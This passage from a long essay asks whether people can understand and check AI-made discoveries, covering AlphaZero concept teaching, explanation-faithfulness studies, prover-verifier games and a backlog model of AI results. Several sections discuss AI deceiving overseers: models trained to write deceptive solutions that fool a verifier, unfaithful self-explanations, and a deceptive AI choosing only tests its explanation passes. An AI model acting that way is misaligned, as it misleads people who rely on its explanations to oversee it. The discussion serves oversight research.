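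Another case that Dharna and colleagues collected involved a real machine. Researchers trained a neural network to control the magnets that hold extremely hot gas in place in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. The network kept the gas stable for two seconds, which amazed the reactor's physicists because they had thought it impossible. It had used magnetic coils that were there for another purpose. The physicists understood this very quickly and asked the team not to do it again, because the mechanical strain might eventually break the reactor. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and it succeeded without them.

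The physicists knew something about the reactor that the network had not been given. If they had assumed they couldn't understand a solution they would never have thought of, they might have kept using it until the reactor broke.

### Move 37

Game strategies are easier to judge, because the rules determine who wins. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, although Go players learn from childhood to play it only on the third or fourth line. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the company's own Go expert struggled to explain the move, and the people watching spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan behind it.

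AlphaGo won the game, and David Silver, who led the project, says the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. During 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard human patterns for opening play in the corners, then abandoned some for its own patterns, which top players now study. Human play has improved since, according to 2023 research that Dharna and colleagues cite.

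In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals, partly by making bets many times larger than the pot. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with beginners. The professionals still lost even though the organisers gave them a record of the program's hands at the end of each day. Large bets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

People sometimes understand a strategy but choose not to adopt it. In the war game Diplomacy, a program called Diplodocus played Germany as a naval power, leaving its border with France weak and relying on France not to attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, can explain why this works and suspects it would improve his average result. He still won't play the full opening, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could have won more safely.

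### Teaching four grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Players picked up these ideas by watching the machines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from inside AlphaZero and teach them deliberately. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible moves.

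They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in its training. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered and rejected. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which one can write as a list of numbers, *v*. Let *z*⁺ be the network's activity at some point in the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse line. The method looks for a *v* such that

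*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every point along the lines. Here the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. If *v* stood for "control of space", for example, the condition would say that the preferred line always scores at least as high for space as the worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality goes the other way. Many lists could satisfy these conditions, so the method chooses one with the smallest total size, which tends to make most of its entries zero.

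This produced many candidate concepts, including ideas that people already knew and patterns that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another machine could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept, tested it on new ones, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

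Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They fed 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games into the network. In one late layer, the network's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

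The four players tested were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). All are grandmasters, the highest title in chess, and among the world's best players. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's answers, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

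| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which seems to waste a move, draws the pawn forward and leaves the opponent's king less safe. In one continuation, this lets AlphaZero give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. The grandmaster saw the point after studying the answer and called the move "clever". On new puzzles for the same concept, the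 grandmaster's score rose from none out of four to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved partly because they had learned to expect odd moves. The machine students had a comparison group that would reveal such an effect, but the grandmasters did not. Luck could also explain several individual results, because there were only four puzzles per concept at each stage. But the scoring may have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

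Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of teaching. A position fits on a small diagram, the rules are exact, and each game has a clear result. A new medical theory, by contrast, might involve thousands of interacting molecules and take years to test.

A more serious limitation is that the first filter removed whatever the student could not learn. The study therefore shows that people can probably learn some of what AlphaZero knows and they don't, but not how much. The 97.6% doesn't measure how much is unteachable either, because some or many of the candidates were familiar ideas or one-off patterns. The student was also a version of AlphaZero, so people might be unable to learn some concepts that it learned easily, and might have learned some that it failed to learn.

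### Is any of these a case of cognitive closure?

Krenn's ten-way entanglement was hard to understand mainly because he was missing an idea that a 1991 paper contained. The random-looking chips and the bent antenna are closer to being too large to survey, since their physics is familiar but too many parts affect one another for anyone to follow all the interactions. The detector collection is a small example of having too many inventions to absorb, since the physicists could explain three designs while dozens remained unexplained. That gap could widen. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* that neural networks can do much of the work of slow simulators, which should speed up the search for designs but not the work of explaining them.

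None of these cases shows that humans are inherently unable to understand something a machine has devised. The best candidates are the detector tricks that physicists still don't understand and the chess concepts that the grandmasters failed to learn. But only a small number of physicists have studied the detectors, and the grandmasters had just a few examples and limited time.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that AI will produce scientific theories that predict accurately but that no human mind can comprehend, and compares them to chess engines whose moves even grandmasters cannot always explain. The comparison mixes two kinds of difficulty, since a move can be hard to explain because it relies on an unfamiliar concept or because it comes from more calculation than a person can follow. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven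 pieces or fewer, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. Strong players can find no plan in long stretches of these wins, but the moves come from exhaustive calculation, not from a concept that the players lack.

AlphaZero is a better test of closure because it formed its own concepts without seeing a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its network contained many human chess concepts. Because AlphaZero and humans are very different kinds of mind, this overlap is modest evidence that what a mind learns depends on the subject as well as on how the mind works, though people invented chess to suit themselves.

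The other programs are weaker tests, since most of them combined parts that people had supplied, in simulators that people had written. Thompson's circuit used physical effects that its designer's simplified picture of a chip left out, but people could investigate those effects. These programs also had no theory of their designs that people could fail to understand. Urania produced a list of settings, and the physicists who studied it were the first to understand why they worked. A superintelligence might have a theory of its own designs, and we can't tell from these cases whether people could follow it.

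## Whether AI can explain its inventions and people can check the explanation

If a superintelligence did have a theory of its own designs, an optimist could argue that people would be well placed to learn it, because teaching is intellectual work and a superintelligence would probably do it better than any human. People could also check what it taught them, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

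The claim about teaching is plausible within limits. Even the best teacher could not overcome cognitive closure or shorten an explanation that is already as short as possible. An AI that could explain its work might not do so, or might not do so honestly, if its developers had trained it only to produce results.

### Finding an answer and checking it

A hard Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a few minutes, because the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver did it. Factoring is similar. Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to make 8,051 might have to try dividing it by 23 primes, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

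Computer scientists describe this difference using two classes of problem. *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. *Xeno-Interpretability* notes that whether the two classes are the same is still an open question, but most computer scientists expect that they differ. If they do, some problems have solutions that are much harder to find than to check, and a person with a laptop could check some work that only a superintelligence could do. If the classes are the same, the solutions would still be quick to check and ordinary computers could in principle find them too, so the optimist's argument doesn't depend on the answer.

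The optimist's argument works only if there is a quick way to check what people want to know, and often there isn't. A completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a puzzle has none. In the Pythagorean triples problem, a valid colouring would be easy to check, but the proof that none exists took up 200 terabytes. Showing that a technology is safe is like showing that no colouring exists, because it means showing that something will not happen.

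Suppose a new drug invented by an AI causes a fatal illness in one patient in 10,000, twenty years after they take it. A trial with 3,000 patients would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one such case, and doctors would have to wait twenty years to see it. The AI could help by explaining how the body breaks the drug down and which molecules the drug binds to. Chemists could test those claims within weeks or months, but they still could not be sure that the explanation had left nothing out.

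Many proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this a hypothesis. The assumption holds for Sudoku but is false, or at least unproven, for the long-term safety of a drug.

### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing every fact and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. Mentioning only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but it would leave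 out the other 98, without which the decision might have been different.

Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full record of the model and its data, while keeping everything relevant to the decision. But some strings of symbols cannot be shortened without losing information, because there are too few shorter strings. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, even counting the empty string.

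The result is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which are random. It doesn't show that the explanations of useful inventions cannot be shortened. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis lost more than 99% of its lines and still proved the same statements. Yampolskiy considers the reply that an AI could stick to decisions it can explain, and objects that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. That is a real drawback, but people might accept it. A hospital could reasonably prefer a slightly less effective drug that its doctors understand.

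His argument is also about how an AI reaches its decisions, but people who use an invention mainly need to know why it works. Krenn's physicists explained the ten-way entanglement without retracing the program's week of searching. Human inventors often can't say where their ideas came from either.

Ordinary science does not meet a standard of complete accuracy. School physics gives the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth as 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is its length and *g* is the strength of gravity. This formula ignores the width of the swing, so a pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side takes about 0.8% longer than predicted. Physicists can calculate the error for other angles. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that approximate laws remain powerful because they can show which variables matter most. It adds that Euclid and Ptolemy described the behaviour of light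 with some success, although both were wrong about how vision works. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar argues that a model can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are incorrect.

The pendulum formula is safe to use because physicists know how large its errors are. They can check it against a better theory and against timings of real pendulums. People who had only an AI's simplified account would need to measure its errors themselves. For the mortgage network, they could apply the two-fact explanation to 1,000 other applicants and count how often it gave the same answer as the network. If it did so 950 times, they would know the explanation was wrong about 5% of the time for applicants like these.

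Yampolskiy compares people listening to a superintelligence with a small child who asks where babies come from. A parent might say that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings babies. A child who hears about the seed and the egg can work out that a different father would have meant a different baby, so by Ylikoski's what-if test they understand a little. A child who hears the stork story cannot work this out but may feel just as satisfied. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tell adults believable lies suited to what each of them can follow.

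### Feeling that one understands

An AI could give people a false sense of understanding without lying. If its developers rewarded it for explanations that people rated highly, it could learn to write explanations that people liked, whether or not they learned anything from them. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) notes that even good explanations can create this false sense of understanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research in which people found explanations of AI systems easy to follow but still misinterpreted them.

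Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems made decisions, with and without a written explanation by a language model. On five-point scales, the explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust in the system by 0.26. Ratings rose most among people who had seen the fewest such charts before. The experiment did not measure whether anyone understood the systems better, so the higher ratings may reflect real learning, an illusion of it, or both.

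Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how an AI would sort wavy lines into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley, and coloured highlighting was supposed to mark that stretch. The experimenters simulated the AI, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it wrong by a chosen amount. For some groups, they moved the highlighting so that only part of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

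| Highlighting in the right place | Average correct predictions | People who named the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

People given an explanation that was 70% correct predicted barely better than chance, but the difference between 85% and 100% correct was too small for the experiment to confirm. Even with perfect explanations, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched how accurately they predicted only when the explanations were fully correct, so people with a faulty explanation could not judge how well they were doing by how well they felt they understood.

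Asking learners to make predictions without help is a better guide than asking how they feel. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the same idea with AI models as the learners. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

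(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, for example, the score would be 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 33%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations gave the predictors some useful information but left out most of what they needed. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, saying its principle was not to take active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

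A second AI could also explain the invention without seeing the first one's explanation. If the two explanations disagreed, people would know where to look for a mistake. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because models trained on similar data could make the same mistake. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were more informative than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. This puts a second AI at a disadvantage in explaining why the first chose something, but the disadvantage should be smaller for an invention, which both can examine.

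Letting two advisers argue in front of a human judge has had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite one study in which debates between people did not make hurried judges more accurate. In another, judges did better when they heard both sides than when they heard a single adviser who was misleading half the time.

People can also check an explanation by testing the invention. An explanation of why a new battery lasts longer should imply something about when it will fail, such as above a certain temperature, and engineers can heat one to see if it does. They should ideally choose the test conditions themselves, since a deceptive AI could suggest only tests that its explanation would pass. But tests only reveal effects that appear soon enough, so they don't solve the problem with the drug.

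### Training models to write for weaker readers

Developers can train models to write solutions that others can check. In a 2024 experiment, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first rewarded a language model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

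The researchers then trained the model in a game with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, sometimes correct and sometimes incorrect. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, and later verifiers were harder to fool. The honest solutions also became easier for people with limited time to judge, even though the training had used only the verifier's judgments. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive solutions.

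The model that learned to write checkable solutions got about 60% of problems correct, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The method also depended on the gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the larger model's. At a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, but they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. People might be unable to check a superintelligence's work for the same reason, though nobody knows how to express that gap as a ratio of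 computing power.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution for the verifier while keeping the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained by a method like the earlier one got 22.3%. This suggests that much of the loss came from making one model both solve the problem and write for the verifier. Kim and Lee add that the single model may also have done worse because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

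This result weakens Yampolskiy's claim that an AI must choose between the best decision and an explainable one. It is still a small result, since the models were small and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Also, every problem in a school mathematics book has a readable solution for a translator to find, but an invention might not have a readable explanation.

A more capable model's reasoning isn't necessarily more helpful to weaker models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how often two small models reached the right answer when given the opening parts of solutions by 12 larger ones. The more accurate large models tended to help less (correlation −0.39), and the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. Accuracy and helpfulness can still go together, since Kimi-K2-Thinking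 ranked first for helpfulness and was among the four most accurate. All 12 are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

### Discoveries in unfamiliar concepts

A translator can succeed only if human concepts can express the explanation. *Xeno-Interpretability*, published in September 2026, asks whether machine discoveries will remain easy for people to understand, or whether people will increasingly be able to verify them without understanding them.

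Its formal argument, like Yampolskiy's, is about counting. One can think of a concept as dividing a network's possible internal states into those where the concept applies and those where it doesn't. A network with *N* possible states allows 2 to the power of *N* such divisions, far more than people could ever describe individually. But nearly all these divisions are arbitrary and the network doesn't use them, so the count alone doesn't show that models use concepts that people lack.

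In one of its hypothetical examples, the same pattern of activity appears when a model processes a deceptive promise, a piece of music that departs from its expected ending, or an exception that changes what a law means. A person might call all of these "broken expectations", but the model could be using a more exact distinction.

Researchers who look inside language models keep finding familiar concepts, such as truth and refusal. *Xeno-Interpretability* argues that this is partly because they usually start with a human label and search for something that matches it. This criticism is fair, and it means that not finding alien concepts is weaker evidence that models lack them than it seems. The paper also expects a large overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mostly from human writing. The overlap might shrink if models learned more from one another. In an experiment the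 paper cites, AI agents that started out communicating in human language drifted away from it when training rewarded them only for succeeding at a task.

An AI could use an alien concept to make a discovery that people can still understand. If the concept led it to factor 8,051 into 83 and 97, anyone could check the result by multiplying the two numbers. People would have more difficulty if they needed the concept to explain why an invention worked or to tell when it would fail.

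*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, from July 2026, argues that people usually need to understand AI's discoveries in physics. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast makes accurate forecasts without explicit equations for how air moves. If such a model fails, its developers can retrain it, but it has no stated assumption that they can identify as wrong. This also makes it harder for people to supervise such systems and find out where they stop working.

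People sometimes come to understand an AI's invention only after it appears. The paper's example is the AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was hard to understand at first. Mathematicians then worked out how it was constructed and generalised it in geometric terms that people could follow.

But the paper allows that some subjects may have no simple theory. Many physical laws are simple because what happens at one scale hardly depends on the details at another. An engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe without following every molecule. In parts of chemistry and biology, small-scale details do affect what happens at larger scales, and accurate prediction may be the best anyone can do. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without giving a formula for how they fold, and nobody knows whether there is a simple one.

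A superintelligence might tell people that its invention has no simpler explanation. They could disprove this by finding one, but they might never be able to confirm it, because there is no general method for showing that a description is the shortest possible.

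## Discoveries that arrive faster than people can learn them

Even if people could understand every invention an AI made, they might not have time to learn them all. This argument from speed doesn't depend on cognitive closure or on proofs being too long to read.

### A model of the backlog

Suppose people in some field can absorb 100 new results a year, meaning that at least a few specialists understand each one. If AI produces 100 results in the first year and doubles its output every year, then after *n* years there are 100 × (2ⁿ − 1) results, and people understand 100 × *n* of them.

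| Year | New results | Results so far | Understood so far | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 300 | 43% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,500 | 400 | 27% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 500 | 16% |
| 10 | 51,200 | 102,300 | 1,000 | 1% |

These numbers are invented, so other assumptions are worth trying. If AI tutors tripled the rate of learning to 300 results a year, people would keep up for two years. After five years they would understand 39% of the results, and after ten years less than 3%.

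A good theory could help more, because it can replace many separate results. Someone who learns Newton's theory of gravity can use it to work out the tides, the orbits of the planets and the path of a cannonball. If each theory covered ten results and took no longer to learn than a single result, people would keep up for four years, but they would understand only 81% of the results after five years and 7% after ten. When output doubles every year, learning ten times as efficiently delays falling behind by only a little over three years. To keep up indefinitely, people would also have to double their rate of learning every year, and their waking hours are limited even with an excellent tutor.

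AI's output can't double for ever either, since computing power or questions worth answering would eventually run short. But if it levelled off at 1,600 results a year, the backlog would still grow by 1,500 a year. Even if AI stopped producing results after year five, people would need another 26 years to catch up.

Output might also grow more slowly from the start. *Quo Vadis?* cites a count of AI-related publications in the natural sciences, which rose by just over a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. If output grew by 25% a year, people in the model would understand 61% of the results after five years. But the count covers papers that people wrote about AI or with its help, so it is a poor measure of what AI discovers.

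The model also gives every result equal weight. If 300 of the 3,100 results mattered far more than the rest, people could learn all 300 within the five years. But they would need a way to identify those 300 without studying the other 2,800, and would probably have to ask an AI.

### The burden of knowledge

Learning was a bottleneck before AI made any discoveries. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones called the "burden of knowledge". Researchers can study for longer, or they can specialise more narrowly and work in teams with people who know other things. Jones found signs of both responses among American inventors, who over time became older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in large teams. Other changes, such as how universities and companies organise research,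 may explain part of these trends.

Human research did have one safeguard, because whoever worked out a result usually understood it. Mathematicians made this a rule. According to AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a statement by an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, mathematicians who publish a paper should understand its argument and have checked it themselves. They also give talks about important results and answer colleagues' questions. The group warned that AI can now produce arguments that the person who asked for them can neither understand nor verify. In the model's terms, one person has usually absorbed a human discovery by the time it appears, but an AI's discovery may appear before anyone has absorbed it.

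### A century of progress in a decade

Some forecasts imply a speed-up that would make this problem severe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Their main reason was that the amount of research AI can do is growing much faster than the number of human researchers. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research would start to grow at AI's pace, which they thought would more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. They argued that this could happen even without an intelligence explosion, which would speed up progress further.

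Training a research scientist takes about ten years from the start of university. If a century of progress happened in that time, it would be as if a student had started physics in 1926, when quantum mechanics was new, and graduated into the physics of 2026. Most of what their teachers knew at the start would be out of date.

In the model, if discovery sped up tenfold and then held steady, it would produce 1,000 results a year, and people would understand 10% of them for as long as that rate lasted. This is less hopeless than endless doubling, because tutors and theories that together made learning ten times as efficient would close the gap.

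### The 372 results of October 2026

Mathematicians began to experience this on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and a single AI agent produced nearly all of the results in response to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimated that this much computing cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI said that the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, and special cases of another 27%.

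The 722 papers were a strain because many of them dealt with problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and they had no human author to ask. The number alone would not normally be a strain, since mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year.

Checking went fairly quickly. By 10 October, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, though Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. Andrew Sutherland, who also ran checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but was concerned about those without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

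Understanding has been much more uneven. Mathematicians turned first to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already worked through that proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which contrasted it with other recent AI proofs. OpenAI had also published a second manuscript with a weaker version of the result, which people had edited for readability. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, believed by 22 October that this version was correct, according to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026).

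Some mathematicians recognised their own methods in the solutions. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned, but he already knew the central idea of both proofs, so he had much less to learn than a newcomer would.

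Mathematicians have struggled to understand other papers. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae also reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In late November the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties from his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, adds that nobody had finished checking the proof. Kim's case doesn't fit well with the model, in which a result is absorbed only when people can explain it, because mathematicians can build on a theorem if they know what it states, even if they don't understand its proof.

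But this becomes a problem when machine results depend on one another. OpenAI's model settled a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, so anyone who wants to understand it has to work through all three papers. If later discoveries rest on dozens of earlier ones that nobody has studied, the real backlog will be worse than in the backlog model, which assumes people can learn the results in any order.

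More results arrived before people had dealt with the first batch. On 8 September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the solution's computer-checked Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, so people who had studied the paper had been learning a different argument. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more major results, including a 1,147-page proof that it withheld while five physicists examined it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) described the recent flood of papers as almost impenetrable to human minds.

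Mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the October release contains, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Two months is too short to judge whether they will fall permanently behind. So far they have started with the results that matter most to them, and this has worked well for the most famous ones.

Mathematicians are also trying to learn faster. OpenAI promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends organised collections of results, new ways to track progress, and credit for people who explain mathematics as well as for those who discover it. Credit for explanation could matter a great deal,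 because explaining somebody else's theorem has traditionally done less for a career than proving a new one. The report also recommends that universities put students and early-career mathematicians first. If young people decided they had no future in the subject, there would be fewer people to absorb a growing number of results.

Mathematics may not be a good guide to other fields. A computer can check a proof within minutes, which makes it easy to train AI on mathematics and to discard its mistakes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI's skill doesn't carry over far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.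 When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

### Trials, factories and habits

Kapoor and colleagues also object more generally to forecasts of compressed progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast society is transformed. Regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political resistance all slow the spread of a new technology. They think many AI executives ignore these obstacles. That is less true of Amodei's 2024 essay, which cited slow experiments and clinical trials as reasons why progress would not be even faster.

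The main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Suppose an AI proposed 10,000 promising drugs a year and regulators could approve only 100. Doctors would have to learn about only 100 new drugs a year, and researchers could study how each drug worked during its trial. In the model, a field that can absorb 100 results a year would keep up indefinitely with the inventions people used.

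Trials and gradual introduction also reveal things that nobody would learn by reading about an invention. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed many cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

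Similar delays would apply to new reactors, aircraft, batteries and crops. People would have to build a factory or wait for a harvest, and they could study the first examples before there were millions. Robots might speed up construction, but they could not make a crop grow in a day or reveal in a month what a drug does over twenty years.

But these delays may not last. Kapoor and colleagues ask how people could make drug testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation. If such reforms succeeded, patients would get treatments sooner, but researchers would have less time to understand them first. Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it to learn. Doctors have used general anaesthesia for 180 years and still aren't sure how it works.

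Software faces far fewer physical obstacles. One of OpenAI's October results concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. For tables with *n* rows, the number of steps in the best known method had grown roughly as *n* to the power of 2.37, and the new result lowers the exponent to 2.25. With a million rows, that would mean about a fifth as many steps if everything else were equal. Other things aren't equal in practice, and thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster. But if someone did, programmers could add the method to common software libraries, and millions of computers could be using it within days.

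The same is true of methods for breaking into computers, trading shares or training AI. A small group can use a new method without building a factory or getting a regulator's approval, although companies do test software and a bank may take years to replace an old system. Improvements to AI itself are the most important case, because they could speed up further discoveries. People would therefore probably have less time to learn about new AI systems than about the medicines and machines those systems invent.

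## How far future inventions can be foreseen

If people knew what AI was going to invent, they could prepare for it or try to stop it, even if they didn't expect to understand it. According to premise 3, they will not have this chance, because nobody can foresee the inventions. Vinge's "opaque wall" is a version of this claim about superintelligence. Two philosophers made the broader claim that nobody can foresee any radically new invention, including those that humans make.

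### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Karl Popper set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. The main steps are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
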